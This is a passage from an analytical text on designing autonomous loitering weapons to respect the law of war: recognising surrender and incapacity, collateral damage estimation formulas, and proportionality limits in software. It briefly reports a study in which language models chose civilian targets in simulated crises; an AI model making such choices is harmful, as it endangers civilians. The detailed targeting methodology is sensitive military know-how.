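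### Who is out of the fight

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). Surrender counts only if the person clearly expresses it, and anyone *hors de combat* loses this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit organisation Article 36, adds that attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that the law does not protect their target.

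Article 40 forbids denying quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis.

Harming people who are out of the fight is the clearest case of useless suffering. If version B attacks an unconscious man, the harm fails even the lenient no-purpose test, because he had already stopped fighting. Surrender also saves lives on the winning side by ending the fighting sooner.

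In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood stresses that a wound protects a person only if it leaves him unable to defend himself, so a badly hurt man who keeps firing remains a lawful target. Wood also points out that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench may hear screams of pain that the pilot of a fast jet cannot.

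If the duty shrinks as the picture gets worse, this standard gives the maker of an autonomous weapon a legal advantage for fitting a cheap camera. Wood partly addresses this by arguing that poor sensors limit the missions on which commanders may use a weapon, though he would still allow very limited systems on critical missions. A reviewer could remove the advantage by asking what the aircraft would have recognised with the best sensors its maker could reasonably have fitted.

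### What the aircraft would have to sense

Engineers can't program "hors de combat" directly. They have to break it into conditions that leave some trace in sensor data.

| Legal condition | What version B might detect | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Weapon on the ground, raised hands, white flag | A man putting down a rifle can look like one about to raise it |
| Capture | Tied hands, guards, position reports from friendly troops | Prisoners and their guards can look like one armed group |
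| Incapacity | Stillness, slumped posture, no weapon in hand | A sniper also lies still, and a man in agony may wave his arms |
| Renewed fighting or escape | Firing, reaching for a weapon, running | A wounded man may crawl towards cover |

Capture is the easiest condition to handle because the aircraft doesn't need to recognise it. Friendly troops know where they are holding prisoners, and the operator can exclude those places before launch.

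Incapacity is harder because an unconscious person can't signal. Lawyers also dispute how far the category extends. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol treats a defenceless enemy as *hors de combat* even if he has not laid down his arms. Wood thinks this is probably wrong, because someone who is neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. Version B avoids part of this dispute by targeting only armed people, but an unconscious man with a rifle beneath him may still match the target profile.

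Under the proviso about fighting and fleeing, a person can lose protection, so a designer might let the aircraft resume its attack when the person moves. That would be risky because the movement might be a wounded man reaching for a bandage. A safer design would let the attack resume only if a human operator allowed it.

### Why surrender is hard to recognise

Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) was the first detailed treatment of this problem. Sparrow, a philosopher, wrote about the ethics and left the legal questions to others. He granted that machines could identify military targets accurately in some settings, so that he could isolate the difficulties that would remain.

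Perception is part of the difficulty. A weapon might find an enemy soldier by matching a body-sized heat source with a radar reflection from a gun. To recognise surrender, it must also detect whether he has dropped the gun, left cover and put his hands up. It may have to do this through smoke, in poor light and while moving.

The other part is context, since the signals vary between countries and types of unit. Sparrow therefore treats recognising surrender as recognising a person's intention to stop fighting, to place himself under the enemy's control, and to signal this so plainly that nobody could reasonably miss it. Humans are very good at reading such intentions. Sparrow expected machines to struggle with this for perhaps several decades, though he saw no reason in principle why they could not learn.

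Even a white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC reports that Belgium, Cameroon and France are among the states that treat it as surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. For version B, the safe response in either case is to hold fire and alert the operator. Engineers can often avoid such questions of interpretation this way when holding fire has few drawbacks.

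Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the treaty protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so attackers don't have to read minds. The person surrendering has to make himself understood, and the usual gestures also make him less dangerous, since he can't easily shoot with empty, raised hands. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine needs a theory of mind, but it doesn't solve the problem of context, because a gesture that is clear to a soldier from the same region may be missing from the machine's training data.

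Wood also says that machines can reliably recognise these gestures and that some existing weapons already do, but his evidence is weak. In a footnote, he says only that certain South Korean sentry guns "are claimed" to demand surrender and recognise several signs of it, citing two articles from 2015. Those guns also defend fixed positions and can call out a warning first. An aircraft overhead has a worse view, and the people below may not know that it is there.

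### How good must the recogniser be?

Sparrow distinguishes three standards. A machine could be required to match how soldiers actually perform, including those who are careless or don't bother to check, or to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort. It could also be required to come close to perfection, on the grounds that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all and that a machine need not be limited by human eyesight.

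He does not choose between the standards, though he thinks people who justify the rules of war by their results should accept the lowest. The middle standard fits the treaty best, since "should be recognized" also refers to what a reasonable attacker would have noticed. But an engineer needs a number. To get one, somebody would have to show trained soldiers the same staged scenes and record how many surrenders they miss.

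### What the evidence shows

People do surrender to machines. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian army claims to have landed ground robots behind Russian lines and taken more than 250 Russian soldiers prisoner in a Donbas operation codenamed "Vivaldi". *Neue Demütigung für Wladimir Putin*, on the German site News.de, describes Russian soldiers apparently surrendering to drones, which Ukraine uses to break their morale.

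People controlled the ground robots remotely, so the operation is weak evidence about whether software could have understood the soldiers, but it does weaken the argument that nobody can surrender to a machine. We can't calculate an error rate from counts of successful surrenders, because they omit everyone who died trying to surrender.

The rate of strikes on wounded soldiers is even harder to estimate. A video may show a drone hitting a man on the ground without showing whether he could still fight or what the operator could see. An investigator would need the full recording, the orders, and the cases in which operators held fire.

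Software for this task appears to have had very little public testing. The closest recent work concerns rescue. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to help medics judge from a distance which soldiers are injured. The researchers used a small drone to film healthy cadets acting out six behaviours. Four represented injured soldiers (an arm wound, a head wound, limping, and walking and then collapsing) and two represented uninjured soldiers (crawling and running). The system identified the correct behaviour 85.7 per cent of the time.

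That is encouraging for medics, who make the final decision themselves, but version B would face a harder task. The cadets wore chest straps that measured their heart rate and breathing, which enemy fighters would not. Since the cadets were healthy, Ahmad and colleagues altered their readings to resemble those of injured people, using a model trained on the records of more than 90 intensive-care patients. They warn that video alone is unreliable when the drone's angle is poor, the picture is blurred or something blocks the view.

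The six behaviours don't match the legal categories either, and none of them is surrender. A limping man can still shoot. The study counts crawling as uninjured behaviour, but a man who crawls may be dying. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the software could identify who is *hors de combat*.

### Ten thousand encounters

Suppose version B nevertheless has a good recogniser, and aircraft of this type meet 10,000 fighters, of whom 200 are out of the fight. The recogniser correctly identifies 95 per cent of those 200 and wrongly holds fire on 5 per cent of the other 9,800.

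The recogniser spares 190 of the 200 people who can no longer fight and misses 10. It also spares 490 people who can still fight, so only 190 of its 680 holds, or 28 per cent, are correct. Its error rate is the same in both groups, but most of its holds are mistakes because the group that can still fight is 49 times larger.

A commander who reviews these holds will see that almost three in four spared an active enemy. At the 5-metre setting, which stops 85 people in 100, attacking those 490 would have stopped about 417, some of whom may since have shot at friendly troops. The 10 people the aircraft failed to recognise as unable to fight are much harder to notice, because they appear in the log as ordinary attacks on enemy fighters. The commander will probably ask the maker to change the threshold so that the aircraft holds fire only when it is more certain that a person can no longer fight.

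The table shows what the maker might offer. The "cautious" and "loosened" settings are also invented.

| Setting | Finds | Wrongly holds on | People out of the fight attacked | Active fighters spared | Holds that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99% | 15% | 2 | 1,470 | 12% |
| Original | 95% | 5% | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| Loosened | 80% | 1% | 40 | 98 | 62% |

The loosened setting attacks four times as many protected people as the original, although it looks much better in the last column. Overall accuracy is just as misleading, because the loosened setting classifies 98.6 per cent of the 10,000 people correctly and the original 95 per cent. A recogniser that never held fire would score 98 per cent and attack all 200 protected people. The requirement should therefore limit the share of protected people whom the aircraft attacks, and reviewers should not accept a single accuracy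 figure as evidence.

The share of people who are out of the fight also varies from place to place. After a heavy bombardment it might be 2,000 in 10,000. The original setting would then make 2,300 holds, and because 83 per cent of them would be correct, the commander would have little reason to complain. But it would attack 100 protected people instead of 10. An area with many wounded people is the worst place to use version B, even though its recogniser would appear to work best there. The operator could be required to keep it away from recently shelled positions.

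### Faked surrender

If raised hands always stop the aircraft, some fighters will raise them and then go back to shooting. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, which Article 37 of the Protocol forbids. Sparrow observes that a machine that can't recognise perfidy would be easy to fool, and that telling a false surrender from a real one is harder than recognising the gesture of surrender.

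Suppose 300 of the 9,800 active fighters learn to fake surrender and the recogniser holds fire on 95 per cent of them. That adds 285 holds to the 475 mistaken holds among the other 9,500 and the 190 correct ones. The total is now 950, and the share that are correct falls from 28 to 20 per cent. This gives the commander a stronger case for loosening the threshold, which would lead to more attacks on people who surrender honestly.

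Not everyone in the group of 300 would be breaking the law. Sparrow notes that fighters may stop firing when a stronger enemy appears, hoping it will leave them alone. He also thinks that a soldier who sincerely surrenders to a machine that can't take prisoners may take up arms again if no troops come for him within a reasonable time. From the air, that soldier would be hard to tell from someone who had faked surrender.

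Software that distrusts a gesture because some fighters have abused it would punish the next person who makes it for what someone else did. Sparrow suggests that recording and transmitting what happens would at least let people identify and prosecute perfidy. For version B, the aircraft could keep filming after every hold and send the images to the operator, who can judge whether that person has resumed fighting.

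### Barring human targets

The simplest solution is never to let an autonomous weapon select a person as a target. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) proposed this in a working paper that allowed narrow exceptions for automatic defences but none for attacks on people.

The ICRC argues for the same ban mainly because the user must judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike it might make will be lawful. This is feasible if the target's legal status is likely to stay the same, as a warship's usually does. But a soldier's status can change within seconds, and the user doesn't know which soldier the weapon will select. The ICRC adds that wounded people may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or move towards enemy lines to get help, and that no general target profile could list every such sign.

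It also connects the problem with the denial of quarter. If an army releases many weapons that can't recognise surrender or incapacity, it can expect them to strike people who are out of the fight, perhaps leaving no survivors. Sparrow notes that it is legally unclear whether armies must preserve the opportunity to surrender or only avoid denying it deliberately. On the second reading, an officer who uses these weapons but wishes they were better at recognising surrender has not denied quarter.

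Wood, who opposes a general ban on autonomous weapons, accepts in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a weapon certain to kill every enemy fighter would be unlawful. He thinks autonomous weapons will arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are *hors de combat*, unless armies use them in ways that make this unnecessary, such as a single strike that cannot go on to kill the people it wounds. Version B seems to fit this exception because it carries only one charge, but it could still attack someone whom artillery wounded an hour earlier. The cap on repeat strikes would not prevent this, because it covers only places where other aircraft have just attacked.

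The ICRC is persuasive about the difficulty, but its claim that only humans can reliably assess context is less convincing. Soldiers also miss surrenders, and a machine that missed fewer would save lives. Hardly any public evidence shows a machine doing better than soldiers, which supports a ban for now. A ban would also be far easier to check than an error rate, since inspectors could look at the target profile.

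### Asking a human, or narrowing the task

An army that keeps version B could require an operator to approve each attack on a person. Only this solution gives someone a chance to notice the 10 people whom the recogniser misses. At 30 seconds per image, 10,000 decisions would take about 83 hours of operators' time. Sparrow shares Schmitt and Thurnher's worries about jamming and speed, and adds that such a weapon would no longer be autonomous under the usual definition. Losing that autonomy is a real drawback for the army, but it is what people worried about surrender want.

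Having operators review only the holds takes much less time. At the original setting, they could review all 680 holds in less than six hours and release most of the 490 active fighters for attack. At the cautious setting, reviewing the 1,668 holds would still take only about 14 hours. This largely removes the reason for loosening the threshold, provided the operators don't release people carelessly. But nobody reviews the people whom the recogniser misses, so the threshold has to be cautious from the start.

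Another approach is to reduce the number of protected people whom the aircraft considers at all. Sparrow discusses several ways to do this:

- **Surrender beacons.** Every soldier would carry a transmitter that tells machines to hold fire. Irregular fighters would rarely have one, and a soldier who lost his would have no way to surrender unless the machine also recognised ordinary gestures.
- **Less lethal weapons.** These would kill fewer people by mistake, but someone who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked with them either.
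- **Easier targets.** Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the tank, which Sparrow thinks a machine could recognise. Version A already has to cancel its attack when people leave the vehicle, so it would usually respond correctly without understanding why they got out.
- **Only people who are firing.** Someone who is shooting has plainly not surrendered.

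The last option suits version B best. Sparrow objects that enemies would escape the aircraft by holding their fire whenever it came near, but he admits that a weapon that silences enemy guns just by circling would still be useful. Wood suggests a similar rule for wars in which fighters wear no uniforms, where machines could look for people who are aiming or using their weapons. Sparrow and Wood disagree about so much that it is a good sign for the rule that both find it workable.

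The recogniser would still be necessary, because a man can fire and then raise his hands in surrender. But if the rule reduced the number of protected people the recogniser had to identify from 200 to 20, one that finds 95 per cent of them would miss 1 instead of 10.

Sparrow also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A heavy torpedo may run for as long as 40 minutes, but it is on a tight leash because a person chose the ship and checked it before firing. For that reason, if the ship surrenders during the run, sinking it is a tragedy but not a crime. Version B flies for only 30 minutes, but it is on a long leash because nobody has looked at the people it will find. Having the operator watch the area first would help more than shortening the flight.

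These choices lead to a requirement for version B:

*The aircraft shall attack only a person whom it has detected firing within the previous 10 seconds. It shall hold fire if it detects any sign of surrender, capture or incapacity, or if it cannot see the person well enough to check. After a hold, it shall not attack that person unless an operator approves the attack on the basis of a current image. If the radio link fails, the hold remains in force.*

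In staged encounters, the aircraft should attack no more than, say, 1 in 100 of the people who are out of the fight, and there should be enough encounters to support that figure. The maker should report results for surrender and incapacity separately, because an average could hide a recogniser that detects raised hands almost every time but hardly ever detects unconscious people. The actors should include people who fire and then surrender, who surrender with one arm because the other is injured, and who lie still beside a rifle. As with the other thresholds, the staff officers should fix this threshold before the trials, and any later request to loosen it should go back to the reviewers.

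## Setting limits on expected civilian harm

The requirements so far protect the people whom the two aircraft attack, but not a bus driver who is passing when version A hits a tank. The driver's protection comes from proportionality, the rule in Additional Protocol I that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Lawyers apply this rule attack by attack. A reviewer can decide once, for every aircraft of a type, that a charge causes no unnecessary suffering, but nobody can settle in advance whether version A is proportionate, because the same charge might go off in an empty field in one attack and beside a bus in another.

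The rule also concerns the harm expected before an attack. An attack that kills twenty civilians may have been lawful if the attacker had no reason to expect those deaths, and an attack may have been unlawful even if it killed nobody. An engineer therefore has to set the limit on forecast harm. Comparing forecasts with actual deaths over many attacks shows whether the forecasts were accurate.

With version A, it is unclear who can make that forecast, because the operator launches the aircraft without knowing which vehicle it will find or what will be next to that vehicle. Either the operator has to forecast the harm for every vehicle the aircraft might attack in its 4 square kilometres, or the aircraft has to estimate the harm itself once it finds one.

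### How the US armed forces estimate civilian harm

Armed forces already make such forecasts for ordinary strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure. A classified version has since replaced it, so some details may have changed. The procedure starts from five questions, which in shortened form are:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
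2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

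An analyst answers them by working through up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst takes a radius from a table, draws a hazard area around the target, and looks for civilian buildings or gathering places inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis usually stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more exact data and puts more restrictions on the weapon.

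| Level | What the analyst considers | Risk accepted at the edge of the hazard area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US arsenal | Under 10% chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general | The same |
| 3 | One particular weapon and fuze setting | The same |
| 4 | The same weapon, usually set to explode underground or inside the target, with civilians assumed to be indoors | Under 1% structural damage to civilian buildings |
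| 5 | Civilians who remain at risk | No fixed level; the analyst estimates casualties |

The Level 5 estimate is simple enough to do by hand. For each building or outdoor area within the radius, the analyst calculates:

*casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × casualty factor*

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For guided weapons, it is 1 for outdoor areas and for buildings in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half touches.

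For example, a bomb might be aimed at a depot near a house and a market, whose population figures here are invented. The house has two floors of 1,200 square feet each, and a quarter of its floor area, or 600 square feet, lies in the outer half of the radius. The radius also covers 2,000 square feet of the market. If the house holds 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and the market holds 10, the daytime estimate is 0.3 casualties in the house plus 20 in the market, which the analyst rounds up to 21. At night the market is empty and the house holds 5 people per 1,000 square feet, so the estimate is 0.75, rounded up to 1. If the commander may approve up to 5 casualties, the analyst marks the target "Night attack only".

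The method is quick and repeatable, but it leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and drivers. It also omits secondary explosions, for example when a strike sets off ammunition stored at the target, and it assumes that the weapon works as designed. According to a footnote, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. The calculation can't detect that mistake because it assumes the target is the right one, and with version A, the software makes the identification.

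The instruction also describes a technique for moving targets that would suit version A well. The analyst draws the radius around each civilian building near the target's possible route, and a strike inside one of these circles counts as high risk at that level of analysis. Before a mission, staff could draw such circles around every house in the aircraft's area and load them into the aircraft as no-attack areas. The aircraft would not need to estimate anything, and the limit would still work if the enemy jammed its radio. The circles would not protect people travelling between the houses.

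### A figure that decides who must approve

The 2015 instruction calls the figure of 5 in the depot example a noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. If every estimate for a target exceeds this value, the Secretary of Defense or the President makes the decision, unless they have delegated it.

The figure determines who may approve a strike. It cannot determine whether the strike is lawful, because the casualty formula contains no term for military advantage. The fifth question is whether the harm would be excessive and who must decide, and the calculation answers only the second part. With a cut-off of 5, a local commander could approve a strike that would kill three civilians to destroy an abandoned tank, although the strike would almost certainly be unlawful. A strike that would kill eight civilians to destroy a launcher about to fire on a city would need higher-level approval,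 but might well be lawful.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise state that nothing in the method changes anyone's rights or duties under the law of war. French joint doctrine (CICDE, 2014) presents the estimate as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

The history of the cut-off also shows that it was meant to settle who decides on a strike. According to Defense Daily, a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, because four people near him might have been civilians. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer involved in the Omar operation, recalls that the aim was to let commanders act without lawyers second-guessing them. The limit was 30 expected civilian deaths in Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets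 during much of the Obama administration.

Gersten later helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, and sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a higher limit. Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". A check that never stops anything gives civilians little protection beyond the delay and thought involved in making a request, though Gersten may have asked only when he had a good case.

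Chris Woods, of the monitoring group Airwars, thinks the delay and the thought matter, and says there is strong evidence that lower cut-offs lead to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects that a cut-off of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both could be right, because Woods is describing what happens to civilians near the strikes and Deptula is worried about civilians under the enemy's control.

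The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it stopped using cut-off values in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated strikes for the United Nations, said that the Pentagon does not compare predicted deaths with actual ones, so nobody knows whether the predictions are accurate. A cut-off based on an untested estimate can be too strict or too lenient without anyone noticing.

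Policy has since moved further from numerical limits. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. Turse (2026) adds in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Losing records probably makes Garlasco's comparison harder. By August, Rose and Allam (2026) were reporting in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the military had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the backlash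 might lead to a partial restoration.

An engineer therefore can't copy a number from published American policy. The rules for a particular operation may still contain one, but version A's maker would have to leave the value for the customer to fill in.

### How far experts agree

If no official number exists, a developer might try to learn one from experts. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experts' judgements of proportionality are reliable enough to protect civilians. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the researchers works, the main samples were 289 academics who specialise in the law or ethics of war, drawn from 11 countries, and 234 military officers. The officers came from two countries, and the researchers also tested laypeople.

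The study measured reliability in three ways. Convergence means that different people reach similar answers to the same case. Sensitivity means that their answers change when a relevant fact changes, and robustness means that irrelevant influences don't bias their answers. *Unreliable Protection* reports that academics and officers did well on sensitivity, while laypeople did not.

A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, reports that the experts could not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilians an attack on a legitimate target may kill as a side effect. It concludes that this disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance in war. It suggests thinking about proportionality in terms of virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character.

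That conclusion may be too pessimistic. People answering a questionnaire can't ask for more intelligence or suggest a smaller bomb, and commanders who work together under the same orders may agree more than strangers in 11 countries. But a developer training software on expert answers would have to use much the same method as the study, and would run into the same disagreement.

Suppose ten experts consider one target and each gives the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept: 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A developer trains a program to predict their answers. If the training penalises the square of each error, the best single prediction is the average, 9.6, which seven of the ten experts would consider excessive. If it penalises the absolute size of each error, any number from 3 to 5 is equally good. The legal limit would depend on a technical setting that a reviewing lawyer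 might never look at.

Experts' good results on sensitivity suggest that their judgement could be used to compare attacks. If they respond sensibly to the facts of a case, they may agree on which of two attacks is harder to justify even when they disagree about how many deaths either could justify. Software could learn to rank attacks from such comparisons, but a person with authority over the mission would still have to set the limit.

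### Four ways to put a limit into software

Developers have several ways to build a limit into version A, and each guarantees something different.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling for one mission | No attack whose estimated harm exceeds the ceiling | Accurate estimates, and a ceiling that suits every possible target |
| Ethical governor | No attack that breaks a coded rule | Correct facts about the target and its surroundings |
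| Formal model | Every attack passes a list of tests that people can inspect afterwards | The scores for harm and advantage, and the rate of exchange between them |
| Learned judgement | Answers that resemble the training examples on average | Good examples, and a war that resembles them |

**A fixed ceiling** is the easiest to build. Before launch, a commander enters the highest number of expected civilian deaths allowed in an attack, and the aircraft does not carry out any attack above that number. But the commander sets the ceiling without knowing the target. One expected death might be acceptable for a modern tank leading an assault, but not for an old personnel carrier with a broken engine, and version A's target profile may match both. The commander must therefore choose a ceiling that would be lawful for the least valuable vehicle the aircraft might attack. A narrower target profile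 would permit a higher ceiling, which gives the army a reason to narrow it.

Software can also use the ceiling as the Pentagon used its cut-off, by referring any attack above it to someone more senior. It must never treat an attack as lawful just because it falls below the ceiling.

**The ethical governor** is the best-known early design. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed it in 2009 and named it after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It was a program that sat between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It would permit lethal force only if no coded prohibition applied and at least one coded obligation required it. It would then look for a weapon and firing position that kept civilian damage within a limit that rose with the target's military importance.

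Later researchers kept the idea of an explicit check before firing but criticised the rest. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, point out that a 2012 account by Arkin's group focuses more on moral than legal questions and does not explain how to connect the rules to software that learns from data. That connection is essential because if a learned classifier labels a bus as a troop carrier, the governor will apply all its rules correctly and still approve the attack.

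### A formal model in full

Zurek and colleagues propose a formal model that tries to make the connection. They developed the idea in an earlier position paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers), and *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) describes an experimental check. Learned or calculated components recognise the situation and predict what would happen, and explicit rules then determine what the law allows. The two are kept separate so that investigators can later see which test an attack passed or failed.

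The system first lists its options, where an option is a combination of target, weapon and method of attack. It removes those aimed at people or objects that the law protects. For each remaining option *d*, it predicts the possible results *r* and their probabilities *p(r)*, and scores each result for military advantage, *m(r)*, and civilian harm, *h(r)*. It then calculates the expected values:

*M(d) = Σ p(r) × m(r)*  and  *H(d) = Σ p(r) × h(r)*

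An option is available only if it passes five tests:

1. **Choice of target:** no other option gives the same advantage with less harm.
2. **Proportionality:** *H(d) ≤ k × M(d)*, where *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify.
3. **Minimisation:** the ratio *M(d) ÷ H(d)* is at least as high as for any other option.
4. **Goals:** the option achieves the minimum results that the commander set.
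5. **Treaties:** the option uses no forbidden weapon or method.

If several options pass, the system ranks them by military advantage. If none passes, it does not attack.

The paper itself uses a score for civilian welfare, which falls as harm rises. Under its printed formula for proportionality, an attack passes when its military advantage is *no greater* than a multiple of that score, so a larger advantage would make an attack harder to justify. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's own explanation. The second test above follows the explanation.

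The minimisation test has a less obvious flaw. In this example, version A has found a tank beside a block of flats and a damaged personnel carrier alone in a field. The commander requires an advantage of at least 5, and *k* is 0.1. All the scores are invented.

| Option | Expected advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Advantage per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the tank now | 10 | 0.7 | 14 |
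| Wait until the tank leaves the flats | 9 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Attack the damaged carrier | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

All three options are proportionate. Only the carrier passes the minimisation test, because it has the best ratio, but attacking it doesn't meet the commander's goal. Attacking the tank meets the goal but fails the minimisation test. No option passes every test, so the aircraft returns without attacking, even though waiting for the tank to move was a good choice. An engineer could fix this by applying the goal test first and minimising harm only among the options that remain. An option with no expected harm would also need separate handling, because its ratio would require dividing by zero.

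The harder problem is choosing *k*, which puts the whole legal judgement into one number. Attacking the tank now is proportionate if *k* is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05, because the limit would then be 0.5 expected deaths. If the ten imagined experts were considering this tank, their answers would imply values of *k* from 0 to 5.

Zurek and colleagues place the main difficulty one step earlier, in scoring the results. They note that any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that commanders may disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying an occupied hotel. The law allows for such disagreement because it requires only that the judgement be reasonable, but the software has to assign a number every time. They suggest either writing a formula or training a program on results that people have scored.

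The second suggestion puts learned judgement inside a model designed to be transparent. Investigators could still confirm that the aircraft compared 0.7 with the permitted maximum, but they couldn't tell why the program scored a result as it did. Relying on learned judgement for the whole decision would be riskier still. General-purpose language models are poor candidates so far. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three, and all of them chose some civilian targets in simulated crises.

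For version A, the fixed ceiling is the best starting point, because a named person sets it and a lawyer can understand it. The formal model's minimisation test, once repaired, would be a useful addition, because it requires the aircraft to look for a less harmful way to attack even when the first one is under the ceiling.

### Why the average is not enough

All the limits so far apply to expected harm, meaning the average over the possible outcomes. The attack on the tank beside the flats shows what an average can hide. There is a 10 per cent chance that a car with a family of four drives past and the fragments kill everyone in it. There is also a 1 per cent chance that ammunition in the tank explodes and brings down part of the building, killing thirty people. In the other 89 per cent of cases, no civilian dies. The expected number of deaths is:

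*0.10 × 4 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7*

A second tank is in open country, with one farmer working nearby. Attacking it has a 70 per cent chance of killing the farmer and endangers nobody else, so the expected number of deaths is also 0.7. A ceiling on expected deaths would therefore allow both attacks or forbid both.

The Protocol doesn't settle how to compare them either. It refers to harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, and those words can be read in several ways.

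| Meaning of "expected" | Tank beside the flats | Tank near the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely outcome | 0 deaths | 1 death |
| The average | 0.7 deaths | 0.7 deaths |
| The worst outcome with at least a 1% chance | 30 deaths | 1 death |

The attack beside the flats looks better on the first reading and far worse on the last. Even if lawyers agreed to use the average, a figure of 0.7 expected deaths would not settle whether either attack was lawful, because the rule compares harm with military advantage. If both tanks were abandoned and beyond repair, 0.7 expected deaths would be excessive in either place.

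The example also shows how much the risk rating depends on what the estimate includes. The American method leaves out passing cars and secondary explosions. If version A's small charge could not reach the flats directly, an analyst following that method would find no civilians at risk and rate the attack "low".

Secondary explosions have caused disasters. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. According to the Pentagon's account in Defense Daily, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused the strike if he had known.

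Zurek and colleagues' model could also omit the worst outcome because it allows the system to ignore results with extremely low probabilities to save computing time. If an engineer set that threshold at 2 per cent, the calculation would leave out the collapse of the flats. The expected harm would fall from 0.7 deaths to 0.4, and the worst outcome included would be four deaths.

### A second limit, on the worst case

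A limit on rare disasters needs both a size and a probability. "Never attack if ten civilians might die" would keep version A on the ground, because ten people might turn up almost anywhere. A workable requirement would be:

*Version A shall attack only if its estimate of expected civilian deaths is no higher than the mission ceiling, and its estimate of the chance of ten or more civilian deaths is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Both estimates shall include passers-by and secondary explosions. If the aircraft cannot make either estimate, it shall not attack.*

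With a mission ceiling of 1, both attacks pass the first limit. The attack beside the flats fails the second, since its chance of thirty deaths is 1 in 100, ten times the maximum. The aircraft would have to wait for the tank to move. The attack near the farmer passes both limits, but whether it is lawful still depends on how much the tank matters.

Each limit rules out some attacks that the other would allow. If the flats held 300 people instead of 30, the expected number of deaths would rise to 3.4, but a limit on probability alone would not reflect that increase because the chance of a disaster would still be 1 in 100. Some bad attacks would still pass both limits. For example, an attack with a 10 per cent chance of nine deaths has an expected 0.9 deaths and no chance of ten. The staff could rule out some of these attacks by adding another limit, such as a maximum 2 per cent chance of three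 or more deaths. Like the caps on injury, these figures are policy choices.

Limits on single attacks also do little to limit the total harm from a large operation. If an army launched 20 aircraft and each made an attack like the one beside the flats, the expected total would be 14 civilian deaths. If the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one causing thirty deaths would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Lawyers may disagree about whether the 20 launches are one attack or many. The commander can avoid that argument by setting a ceiling for the whole operation and dividing it among the aircraft before launch, so that each can keep to its share without a radio link to the others.

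## Testing whether the system keeps to its limits

The two loitering aircraft now have about a dozen numerical limits, from the minimum detonation distance of 4.5 metres to the ceiling on expected civilian deaths. Before testing whether an aircraft keeps to one of them, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure, what conditions the trials should cover, what failure rate is acceptable, and how confident to be in the result.

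### Turning one limit into a test plan

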